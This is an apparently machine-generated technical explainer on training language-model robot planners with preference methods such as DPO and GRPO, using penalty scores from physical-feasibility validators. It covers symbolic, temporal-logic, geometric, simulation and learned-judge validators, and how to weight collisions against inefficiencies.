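# Training language-model robot planners with penalties from physical-feasibility validators

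## Why language-model plans fail physically, and how preference training works

Penalty-based training teaches a language model to write plans that a robot can carry out without injuring anyone or breaking anything. The model, acting as the planner, turns an instruction and a description of a scene into a sequence of robot actions or waypoints. A validator, which may be a set of rules, a geometric simulation or another model, checks each plan and identifies its faults. Developers use these results in training to make faulty plans less likely, and they want the penalty to be larger for a plan that would drive an arm into a person than for one that wastes a few steps. The method combines robot planning with preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same request.

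### From an instruction to the motors

*CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety reasoning for robots, includes a short prompt for a household planner made up of some worked examples, a task, a description of the environment, and a request for a list of actions or subgoals that should complete the task. The answer might be "go to the table, pick up the cup, go to the sink, put the cup down." Motors can't execute these steps directly, so other software has to turn them into movement.

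Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, divide robot manipulation into three layers. High-level planning produces a list of steps, a short program or a set of geometric constraints. A middle layer turns this into motion, using either a learned skill (such as a network trained to grasp) or a conventional motion planner, which searches for a collision-free path the arm can follow. The actuation layer then drives the joints. Some planners produce lower-level output. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the planner outputs a series of waypoints, each with a target configuration for the robot, an open-or-closed command for each gripper, and the number of small movements needed to get there. A separate executor generates those movements.

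The division of control between the planner and other systems has a large effect on success. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares several arrangements on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra as the planner. Astra averaged 15.56% success when it commanded gripper positions and 9.72% when it commanded joint angles. Success fell to 5.83% when Astra only set subgoals and a specialised robot-control model executed them without supervision. It rose to 25.83% when Astra reviewed the control model's proposed movements four at a time and could accept, change or reject them.

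A plan can therefore read well and still fail physically. Song and colleagues observe that plans made purely in language often lack a numerically consistent representation of the physical world and may break geometric, kinematic or contact constraints. Feasibility also depends on the robot's body. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a motion within one arm's reach may be beyond another's. A plan is physically feasible if the specific robot can execute it in the specific scene, given the robot's reach, size, load and stability and the obstacles around it.

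### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a robot has to put a knife away, and its plan is to go to a closed drawer and place the knife inside, with no step for opening the drawer. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can start. Placing the knife inside requires an open drawer, so the robot cannot start that action.

Other plans contain an action that the robot cannot perform. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thin plate lying flat on a table. A gripper coming from above has nothing to close on, so the robot must first slide the plate to the table's edge. A plan that skipped this step would still pass a check against a symbolic description that only listed the plate as graspable.

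A plan can also achieve its goal and still be dangerous. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* with the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." Putting the knife on the table follows the instruction but leaves the knife within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer follows the instruction safely. Putting it on the table would be harmless if no child were nearby, so the researchers treat danger as a property of the action and the state together.

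Last, a plan may be merely inefficient, such as one that has the robot carry a cup to the sink the long way round the table, which uses extra time and battery power. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) scores efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the length of the model's plan, so a ten-action plan scores 0.6 if six actions would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues give full credit to redundant steps that affect neither feasibility nor safety.

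### How often strong models still fail

The answer depends on how much physics the test includes. Many tests include none and use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists the objects, each action's preconditions and effects, the starting state and the goal, so that a program can check any plan.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described 50 such tasks to models in ordinary English and used the PDDL, which the models did not see, for checking. The tasks ranged from stacking blocks to assigning hospital beds, and ten had no solution. In the offline condition, the model wrote the whole plan at once. In the online condition, it acted step by step, could query the current state at any time, and failed the episode if it attempted an inapplicable action, meaning one whose preconditions did not hold. The best configuration solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline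 and 40% online. With every prompting strategy, 46% to 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action. Online, the models queried the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Across both conditions, they recognised an impossible task in 8.9% of episodes.

Those figures are for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller siblings, which the researchers chose because they do not reason at length. They are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models the full PDDL for 360 freshly generated tasks, many of them very large, and checked every plan with a standard validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner and none for GPT-3.5. It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. *End-to-end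 PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without any added planning machinery, had an average success rate of about 97% on tasks taken from PlanBench, an older suite. Missed preconditions are therefore a much smaller problem than they were, provided that all the preconditions are written down.

Results are worse in real scenes, which come without such a list. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 157 household, navigation and science tasks in simulated environments. Astra completed 80.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1%, Anthropic's Fable 63.7% and its Opus 5.5 48.4%. The models also traced paths through 56 scenes. Astra's path started and ended in the right parts of the image 35 times, but 21 of those paths failed a boundary condition in three dimensions. Gemini 4 Argon got 45 paths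 right in the image, but 16 of them failed in three dimensions. It had ten failures due to collision alone.

Maurya and colleagues tested understanding and execution separately. GPT-5.5 met their standard for identifying the physical constraints in 74.1% of cases and wrote a correct high-level plan in 69.5%. On the 16 tasks where they let it act through predefined movements, with feedback after each movement, it succeeded 11.3% of the time. Giving it the exact positions of the objects raised that only to 18.8%, so errors in locating objects explain little of the gap. On physical robots, success depends heavily on the task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects but in none of 11 attempts at inserting a plug. Simulated scores can also overstate a planner's ability. *Revealing and Bridging the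 Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that lenient contact models in navigation simulators may hide physically infeasible movements.

Causal-Plan-Bench goes after the reasoning behind a plan. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, built it from first-person videos of people at work and a smaller share of robot footage. It has 1,200 questions, 100 for each of 12 tasks, in four groups:

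- executability: what must hold before an action can start
- effects: what the action changes
- composition: how steps depend on one another
- robustness: how to repair a plan after something goes wrong

The questions on executability and effects are multiple choice with four options. For composition and robustness, the model writes a free answer, which GPT-5.6-sol marks against an expert-approved rubric. Human experts scored 86.97 out of 100 overall, compared with 43.04 for Astra, 38.18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.99 for GPT-5.6-sol. Astra's weakest group was effects, where it scored 39.67 and random guessing would score about 25.

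The benchmark scores answers to questions about videos, and no robot moved, so a score of 43 does not mean that 57% of a model's plans are infeasible. GPT-5.6-sol both wrote the candidate questions and marked the answers. Its marks were about three points higher than the human experts' but tracked them closely. The benchmark does show a wide gap between people and the best models on questions about preconditions and consequences, and it provides some evidence that training narrows the gap. Lu and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on a million examples from the same pipeline and raised its score from 33.23 to 45.28, above Astra's. Familiarity with the question format may explain part of the gain, but the model also improved by 3.5 to 4.9 points on three outside benchmarks.

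A feasible plan can still be dangerous, and greater planning skill does not remove the danger. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks from their benchmark, DESPITE. The models saw facts such as a child's presence but were not told which actions were dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on more than 28%. Among 18 open models, the share of feasible plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they were feasible, stayed between 38% and 57%. The researchers accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, developers can't count on training for feasibility alone to make plans safe.

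### Learning from pairs of plans

Preference training starts from a preference pair, which is two plans for the same task, one marked preferred and the other rejected. In most language-model training, people supply the marks. For a robot planner, a validator can supply them by comparing the faults it finds in each plan.

To learn from such pairs, a developer needs an assumption about how quality produces preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Each plan $y$ for a task $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that the preferred plan $y_w$ beats the rejected plan $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

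$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The older way to train on preferences is to train a second model to predict the reward, then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning until its answers earn high rewards. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The drawbacks, according to Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, are that the reward model is usually as large as the language model and the reinforcement learning is hard to tune. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model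 nor reinforcement learning.

It rests on a piece of algebra. For a given reward, theory says exactly which model would strike the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. That best model, $\pi^*$, takes the starting model's probability for each plan and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the plan's reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

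Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible plan. But it is the same for both plans in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the language model can supply. DPO puts the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimises this loss:

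$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the prompt, meaning the instruction and the scene description.
- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected plan.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to plan $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
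- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training began.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the change in plan $y$'s log-probability since preference training began.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

The quantity inside the sigmoid, called the implicit reward gap, is $\beta$ times the increase in the preferred plan's log-probability advantage over the rejected plan, relative to the reference model. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred plan by 3 and lowers that of the rejected plan by 7, the advantage grows by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is then 1 and the loss for that pair is about 0.31. A gap of 3 would give a loss of about 0.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the preferred plan becomes less likely, provided that the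 rejected plan's log-probability falls further.

The loss measures each preference relative to the reference model, so a preference that the model already had before training does not reduce it. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from the reference. A large $\beta$ turns a small shift in probabilities into a wide gap, so the loss flattens out and the model stays near the reference. If $\beta$ is small, the model has to shift much further to reach the same gap and risks losing other abilities.

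Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that needs no preference pairs. The model writes several plans for one prompt, a scoring program rates each, and training makes the plans that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If four plans incur penalties of 0, 1, 1 and 10, the average is 3, so the plan with a penalty of 10 is 7 points from the average, while the others are 2 or 3 points from it. Lu and colleagues used GRPO for the last stage of their planner's training, which raised its robustness score from 39.13 to 45.17.

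### A collision and a detour count alike

DPO has no counterpart to that penalty of 10. For a robot that must pass through a doorway, the rejected plan in one pair might hit a person standing there, while the rejected plan in another might take a route two metres longer than necessary. Before training, the model equals its reference, so both pairs have a gap of zero and a loss of 0.69, and training starts to widen each gap with the same force. Amini and colleagues point out that DPO accounts for which of the two answers is better but not for how much better it is.

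Human labels can carry some of this information by accident. If ten people compare the plans, all ten will reject the collision and perhaps six will reject the detour, and the model will learn a weaker preference from the split vote. A validator that always marks the plan with fewer or milder faults as preferred never produces a split vote, so the loss rewards an ever wider gap for the detour just as it does for the collision.

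Because plain DPO ignores severity, how strongly it initially trains against a fault depends on how often that fault appears in the training pairs. With 900 detour pairs and 100 collision pairs, nine-tenths of the initial training signal is against detours, and a competent model's plans are likely to contain far more small inefficiencies than crashes. Amini and colleagues address this by subtracting a margin from the reward gap in DPO's loss, with a larger margin for pairs whose plans differ more in quality. Setting the margin requires a score for how bad each plan is. A validator that grades severity already computes these scores, but plain DPO discards them and keeps only which plan is better.

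## How validators check a robot plan

How far a validator's high score can be trusted depends on who or what makes the judgement. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 validators for robots and divided them into four families: people, fixed rules, trained models, and signals from the robot's own control model, such as its uncertainty about the next action. It found that the fewer resources a validator needs, and the earlier and more often it gives verdicts, the weaker a high score is as evidence of success at the task. A person's judgement comes closest to the intended task, but hiring people to inspect every plan in a long training run would be too expensive. A control model's uncertainty takes almost no resources to obtain, but it measures how familiar a plan is, so a plan that fails can still score well if it looks familiar. Rules and trained models are therefore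 the practical choices for scoring plans in bulk.

| Validator | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Plan, formal description of actions, start and goal | Class of verdict, first faulty step | The written preconditions hold and the plan reaches the written goal |
| Temporal logic | Trajectory, rule about order, timing or distance | True or false, or a signed margin | This trajectory obeys this rule |
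| Geometric and kinematic | Waypoints, models of the robot and the objects | Pass or fail, or a clearance | The robot can reach the waypoints and clears the modelled objects |
| Simulation | Plan, controller, physical model of the scene | Record of the resulting motion and events | The plan worked in that simulated world |
| Learned judge | Instruction, image or text, plan or trajectory | Verdict, score or written criticism | A model rates the plan as good |

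### Checking preconditions with VAL

VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) is the usual program for checking plans against PDDL, the formal notation for actions and goals, and most planning competitions use it. VAL begins at the starting state and tests whether the first action's preconditions hold. If they do, it adds the facts the action makes true, deletes those it makes false, and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds.

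If a plan puts a knife into a closed drawer, the check fails at that action. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, explain that stopping there makes sense because an impossible action leaves the next state undefined, so later errors are consequences of the first. A validator that stops at the first failure therefore finds only one precondition fault in a plan that may contain five, which matters when scoring plans by counting faults.

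Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, sort VAL's output into five classes:

- format error: the text is not a readable plan
- precondition violation: an action cannot start
- safety-constraint violation: the plan breaks a rule that must hold throughout
- goal not satisfied: every action works but the goal is not reached
- success

The safety rules are written in PDDL3, an extension of the PDDL planning language that can express constraints on the whole course of a plan. One rule forbids placing any block on a fragile block at any time. A plan that puts a block there and removes it one step later breaks the rule, even if the final arrangement is correct.

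These classes do not include inefficiency. The verifier in *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints, compares the plan's cost with the lowest possible cost and labels the plan invalid, suboptimal or optimal. If an action is not in the expected format, the verifier substitutes the valid action with the closest spelling, so it can approve a plan that differs from the one the model wrote.

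Papers also define "valid" differently. Kumar and Cohen call a plan valid if it breaks no constraint, whether or not it reaches the goal. When they asked DeepSeek V3 to find routes through a small two-room grid without examples, 16% of its plans were valid in this sense, and none reached the goal. *LexiCon*'s verifier would label all of them invalid.

Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard faulty plans because a language model, unlike a conventional planner, does not guarantee that its plans are valid. But VAL's verdict is reliable only if the PDDL is correct, and a language model that also writes the PDDL may describe the world incorrectly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most model-written PDDL on the Planetarium benchmark had correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the correct meaning. Current models probably do better, but a syntax check would not find the remaining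 errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) also question VAL itself, because its code contains many speed optimisations that make it hard to confirm that the program follows PDDL's intended rules exactly.

VAL doesn't work with shapes either. King's College London's web page for the tool, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists support for actions that take time and change a quantity continuously, so VAL could track a draining battery. But if the PDDL describes a doorway only as connecting two rooms, VAL accepts a plan to carry a table through it, however wide the table is.

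### Rules about timing and distance

A rule in temporal logic can require that something always hold, eventually happen, or come before something else. A program can test a trajectory, meaning the robot's state at each moment, against the rule. Some forms of temporal logic give a signed margin instead of a yes or no. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table. Closing at 0.1 m gives a margin of 0.15, while closing at 0.3 m violates the rule, with a margin of −0.05.

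For a rule that must hold throughout, the margin comes from the worst moment. If an arm has to stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and $d(t)$ is the distance in metres at time $t$, then

$$\text{margin} = \min_t \big(d(t) - 0.5\big)$$

A trajectory whose closest approach is 0.2 m scores −0.3, and careful movement during the rest of the task cannot raise that.

Other checkers, such as SafeManip, report whether the robot broke a safety rule, when, and for how long. SafeManip turns each rule into a small state machine and runs a recorded simulation through it. It reads exact positions from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate them from its sensors, and errors in those estimates could make the verdict wrong.

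Developers can also apply the margin to a predicted trajectory to get an early warning. One way is to run the predictor on past cases, record its errors, and widen each new prediction by enough to have covered, say, 95% of those errors. The 95% figure holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and training a planner against the check changes that distribution.

A temporal-logic check misses any hazard that nobody wrote a rule for. Having a language model write the rules saves labour but introduces another source of error. Code-as-Monitor, another system in the survey, generates its own monitoring code and tests whether the code runs but not whether it expresses what the task requires.

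### Reach, collision and support

The first geometric check is whether the arm can reach every waypoint in the plan. For each one, a program searches for joint angles that would put the gripper there without exceeding the arm's limits, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. If it finds none for a waypoint, the arm can't carry out the plan.

Collision checks measure the distance to obstacles. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) measure the clearance from marked obstacles at every waypoint and at ten points along the straight line between consecutive skills. The smallest value is the plan's collision margin.

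Checking only sampled points along a path can miss obstacles between them. On a line 1.1 m long, ten intermediate points are 10 cm apart. Suppose a rod 1 cm thick stands on the line, halfway between two of them. Each point is 4.5 cm from the rod's surface, so the program reports 4.5 cm of clearance for a path that goes straight through the rod. A swept-volume check avoids this error by computing all the space the robot's body fills during the movement and testing it for overlap with obstacles. It can also include the elbow and forearm, which a check on the gripper alone leaves out, but it needs more computation and an accurate model of the whole robot.

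A real robot does not follow its path exactly. Reachability-based trajectory design, which Wan and colleagues describe, computes in advance every state the robot could reach while following a path, including the effect of the controller's tracking error. The robot then uses only paths whose reachable states avoid the obstacles it senses. Each path ends with the robot braking to a stop, so if no new path passes this check, the robot finishes the last verified one. The method deliberately overestimates the reachable region, so it rejects some safe paths, especially in narrow openings, where the extra allowance can fill the whole gap.

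Every geometric check needs a threshold, and changing it reduces either false acceptances (bad plans that pass) or false rejections (good plans that fail) while increasing the other. Noh, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Edit-As-Act*, using a system that rearranges furniture and other objects in three-dimensional scenes. Their validator draws a box around each object and rejects a move if the boxes overlap by more than a set tolerance. It also requires at least 60% of an object's base to rest on the surface below. A vision-language model gave the results of 63 editing tasks scores out of 100.

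| Collision tolerance | Follows the instruction | Keeps the scene coherent | Physically plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 66.5 | 84.5 | 90.2 |
| 1 cm (default) | 69.1 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| 3 cm | 68.9 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| No validator | 55.3 | 75.1 | 86.0 |

The loose tolerance let near-collisions through, and plausibility fell by 3.7 points. The strict tolerance made the validator reject more good placements, so the planner ended up using worse ones. Noh and colleagues write that strictness slightly improved plausibility, but in their own figures it fell by 1.5 points from the default. With only 63 tasks, differences this small could be chance, and the scoring model gave slightly higher scores than human raters did. Removing the validator did more damage than either change of tolerance, but it also removed the checks on logic and context.

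Geometric checks also don't test whether a placement serves its purpose. In one failure, the system was told to place a chair next to a desk. It put the chair beside the desk without a collision, but facing the wall.

### Running the plan in simulation

A simulator shows what happens when a controller tries to carry out the plan. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) uses one to test drone programs that a language model writes from a mission description. With checks of the program text alone, the delivery drones flew straight at their destination and hit a building in 8 of 10 runs. The code was correct, and the fault appeared only when the program ran among buildings.

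Simulation can also show that plans scoring well on a plausible measure of quality are actually worse. In an early physics-based test, the smoother trajectories, which Ramesh and Huang had treated as better, were less safe. They gave the controller less time to settle, which raised the risk of unwanted contact.

Many simulators judge success only by the final state, such as whether the cup is on the shelf, so a robot that smashed a plate on the way would pass. Wan and colleagues report that benchmarks with a separate safety check consistently find that robot control models that complete more tasks are not safer.

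The simulator's physics may also be wrong, which a few real trials can test. Astu and colleagues flew three accepted programs once each on a small drone in an open field, under supervision, and all three worked. The process is also slow for a training run that has to score many thousands of plans. Producing an accepted program took from about two minutes to 2.4 hours per mission, including rewrites after failures.

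### Learned judges

None of these checks would reject a plan to carry a full glass of water over a laptop unless someone had written a rule against it. A learned judge might reject the plan without such a rule. The judge is usually a language model or vision-language model that takes the instruction, the scene and the plan as input, and uses what it learned in training to assess whether the plan is acceptable.

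*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a validator called the Safety Inspector. It receives the task, an image, a list of safety rules and a plan made of simple actions such as grasp and put. It then passes or fails the plan. If the plan fails, the inspector returns a full list of the rules that apply and a corrected plan. In one example, a robot is told to put a roll of tape on a shelf, and the safe plan is to first move a nearby pair of scissors out of the way.

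Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models as inspectors and tested them on 390 samples from 30 scenes that were not in the training data.

| Underlying model | Correct pass or fail decision | Correction exactly as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.7% | 67.1% |

The second measure covers only the bad plans that the inspector correctly rejected, and it may count a different but equally safe correction as wrong. Even so, the gap suggests that an inspector like this is more reliable at rejecting bad plans than at writing the preferred plans to pair with them.

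The decision scores do not separate false acceptances from false rejections. An accuracy of 97.7% means nine wrong decisions out of 390. If 90 of the plans were unsafe, nine false acceptances would mean that the inspector let through 10% of the unsafe plans, while nine false rejections would mean that it caught every unsafe plan but rejected 3% of the safe ones. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately because the errors have different consequences. When a validator selects training data, a false acceptance trains the planner on a plan that fails, while a false rejection only discards a usable example. When it controls a moving robot, a false acceptance can damage hardware. Training against a validator demands even more of it, because the planner may learn to exploit its errors.

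An accuracy figure also applies only to the kind of input used in the test. The survey describes one judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and model-generated video of the same tasks. It also cites a study in which leading multimodal models made errors that people would easily avoid, such as counting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Wu and colleagues say their inspector does not replace collision avoidance or formal verification.

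### Combining rules with a judge

A hybrid validator uses rules for what a program can calculate and a learned model for the rest. AeroEval applies them in stages. Ordinary code first parses the drone program and looks for calls to functions that the drone does not have. A language model then checks the order of the calls and whether the program covers the whole mission. If the program passes, it runs in the simulator, and for missions with no single correct route, a language model also examines the flight. A program that fails any stage is sent back to be rewritten, along with an explanation of the failure.

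Astu and colleagues compared three versions on five types of mission, with ten runs of each and up to three rewrites per run. The success rate was 44% with only the program check, 56% with only the flight check, and 88% with both. The checks caught different faults, because invalid function calls are hard to detect from a flight path and collisions are hard to detect from code. But the paper defines success as acceptance by both stages, so the 88% includes any mistakes the judge made.

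Experts labelled 15 flights, rejecting 12 and accepting 3. The judge accepted 3 of the 12 bad flights, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and rejected none of the good ones. With only 12 bad flights, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 53%. Asking the judge again would not help much, since it gave the same verdict three times in a row on 14 of the 15 flights. It also had to work out collisions from a list of coordinates and a written description of the buildings, without a geometric program that could calculate the distances to the buildings directly.

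Requiring every stage to pass reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad plans and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4% of bad plans but reject almost 10% of good ones. In practice, the errors may overlap. AeroEval normally used the same model, o3-mini, to write the programs and to judge them, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps.

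The alternative to a veto is to average the scores. For example, suppose two plans each go through ten rule checks. Plan A reads well and fails only one check, but it fails because it drives the arm into a person. Plan B is clumsy but safe.

| Plan | Rule score | Judge's score | Average | With a collision veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluent, hits a person | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | Rejected |
| B: clumsy, safe | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Accepted |

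Plan A has the higher average even though it hits someone, because it loses 0.10 on the rules but gains 0.25 from the judge for its fluency. In a preference pair built from these averages, plan A would be the preferred plan, and training would make the model more likely to produce it.

Ramesh and Huang use both approaches. A plan has to pass a few hard checks, and a weighted sum of logarithms then ranks the survivors:

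$$S = \sum_v w_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the plan's score on check $v$, between 0 and 1, and $w_v$ is the check's weight. Because the formula uses logarithms, a very low score reduces the result much more than it would in an ordinary average. With the paper's settings, a plan with 15 cm of clearance scores about 0.95 for collision, and one that cuts 5 cm into an obstacle scores about 0.05. If the weights are equal, the judge would have to rate the colliding plan about twenty times as high to make up the difference.

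The weights can undo this protection. Ramesh and Huang allow values from 0.5 to 2. With 0.5 for collision and 2 for the judge, a colliding plan needs a judge's score only 2.1 times as high to beat a safe one, so a colliding plan rated 0.95 would beat a safe plan rated 0.40. This could happen in their robot test because collision was one of the weighted scores, and the hard checks covered only the plan's format, the existence of the objects and the arm's reach.

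The formula also has a separate term for fragile objects, but its printed sign is wrong. It subtracts the logarithm of a safety score that approaches zero as the violation gets worse. Since that logarithm is negative, subtracting it would reward dangerous plans. The text describes a penalty, and the experiments appear to have used one, so the sign needs to be changed before the formula is reused.

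The results support hard checks more clearly for code than for robots. On a test of secure programming, filtering and ranking eight candidates raised one model's safety score from 0.66 to 0.94. The robot test had 15 scenes, with 12 candidate plans for each. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the planner, the method produced a safe and successful plan in one more scene than taking the first plan did. It made no difference with two other planners and succeeded in one fewer scene with a fourth. Choosing at random among the Qwen2.5-VL-32B plans that passed the hard checks scored 0.73, compared with 0.80 for taking the first plan. A symbolic program judged success, and the plans were not run on a robot or in a physics simulator.

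Having a model choose the weights for each task gave the same robot results as equal weights. After the hard checks, the remaining scores were usually too close for the weights to change which plan ranked first. That finding applies to picking one plan from a list, where only the order matters. Training with penalties also depends on how much the scores differ. A veto discards that information because it records both brushing a shelf and striking a person as "fail". To set severity weights, a developer needs the validator to record what the robot hit and by how much, as well as whether the plan passed.

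## Turning violations into penalty scores and training pairs

A penalty score combines a validator's findings about a plan into one number, which is zero if the validator found no violations. The developer decides how much each kind of violation adds to the score and how to combine those amounts. Both choices affect which plan in a training pair is preferred.

### One opening, three plans

Suppose a wheeled robot 0.50 m wide and 0.60 m long must pass through an opening 0.60 m wide, and a language model proposes three plans. The penalties are illustrative and do not come from a published system.

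| Plan | What the robot does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enters straight at 0.1 m/s | 0 |
| B | Makes an 8 m detour, then enters straight at 0.1 m/s | 0.2 |
| C | Enters turned by 20 degrees at 0.8 m/s and hits the frame | 8 |

Plan C fails because a turned rectangle needs a wider gap. Peng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *EXACT-MPPI*, a navigation method for robots with awkward shapes, measure a robot's width at right angles to its direction of travel, from the outermost point on one side to the outermost point on the other. For a rectangle of width $w$ and length $l$, turned by an angle $\theta$, this is

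$$W = w\cos\theta + l\sin\theta$$

At 20 degrees the width is 0.50 × 0.940 + 0.60 × 0.342, or about 0.675 m, which is 7.5 cm more than the opening. The robot stops fitting at just over 10 degrees.

Each unnecessary metre adds 0.025 to a plan's penalty, so the detour adds 0.2. Hitting a fixed object adds ten times the impact speed in metres per second, so plan C receives a penalty of 8.

### Adding up the violations

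That tariff is a weighted sum:

$$P = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the amount of violation $i$, such as metres of detour or number of dropped objects, and $w_i$ is its severity weight. The simplest version gives every rule the same weight. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of safety rules a plan breaks by the number checked, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules scores 0.2. This score is easy to compute, but it is the same whether the three broken rules concern a late stop or a pedestrian.

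Unequal weights solve that problem, but a plan with many small faults can still get a larger total penalty than a plan with a collision. Suppose a plan for tidying a whole house has no collisions but has 50 small faults, each with a penalty of 0.2. Its total is 10 and Plan C's is 8, so a developer who ranks plans by their totals would prefer Plan C, in which the robot drives into a door frame at 0.8 m/s.

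Raising the collision weight only increases the number of small faults needed to match a collision's penalty. At the original weight, plan C's collision carries the same penalty as 40 small faults. If its penalty were 800, it would equal 4,000 small faults. The higher weight is safer, but enough small faults can still outweigh a collision. The right weight also depends on plan length, since a long task gives the robot more opportunities for small faults.

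Capping the total penalty for inefficiencies at 1 removes the problem, because the tidy-up plan then scores 1 while the collision still scores 8. However, a plan with five inefficiencies then scores the same as one with fifty. A smooth cap preserves the difference. Replacing the inefficiency total $s$ with $s/(1+s)$ gives 0.50 for five inefficiencies and 0.91 for fifty, and the result never reaches 1.

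### Ordered tiers

With more than two kinds of fault, each kind has to outweigh everything below it. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out weights that guarantee this. They put $N$ rules in order of importance, with rule 1 at the top, and give each trajectory the reward

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right), \qquad a > 2$$

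The number $\rho_i$ is the signed margin by which the trajectory keeps rule $i$, scaled to lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. The step function is 1 if the trajectory keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. With three rules and $a = 2.01$, the value used in the experiments, keeping the top rule adds 8.12 to the score, and keeping the other two adds 4.04 and 2.01, or 6.05 in total. The last term in the formula, an average of the margins, can differ between two trajectories by at most 2.01. The lower rules and the margins can therefore make a difference of at most 8.06, so a trajectory that breaks the top rule always scores lower than one that keeps it.

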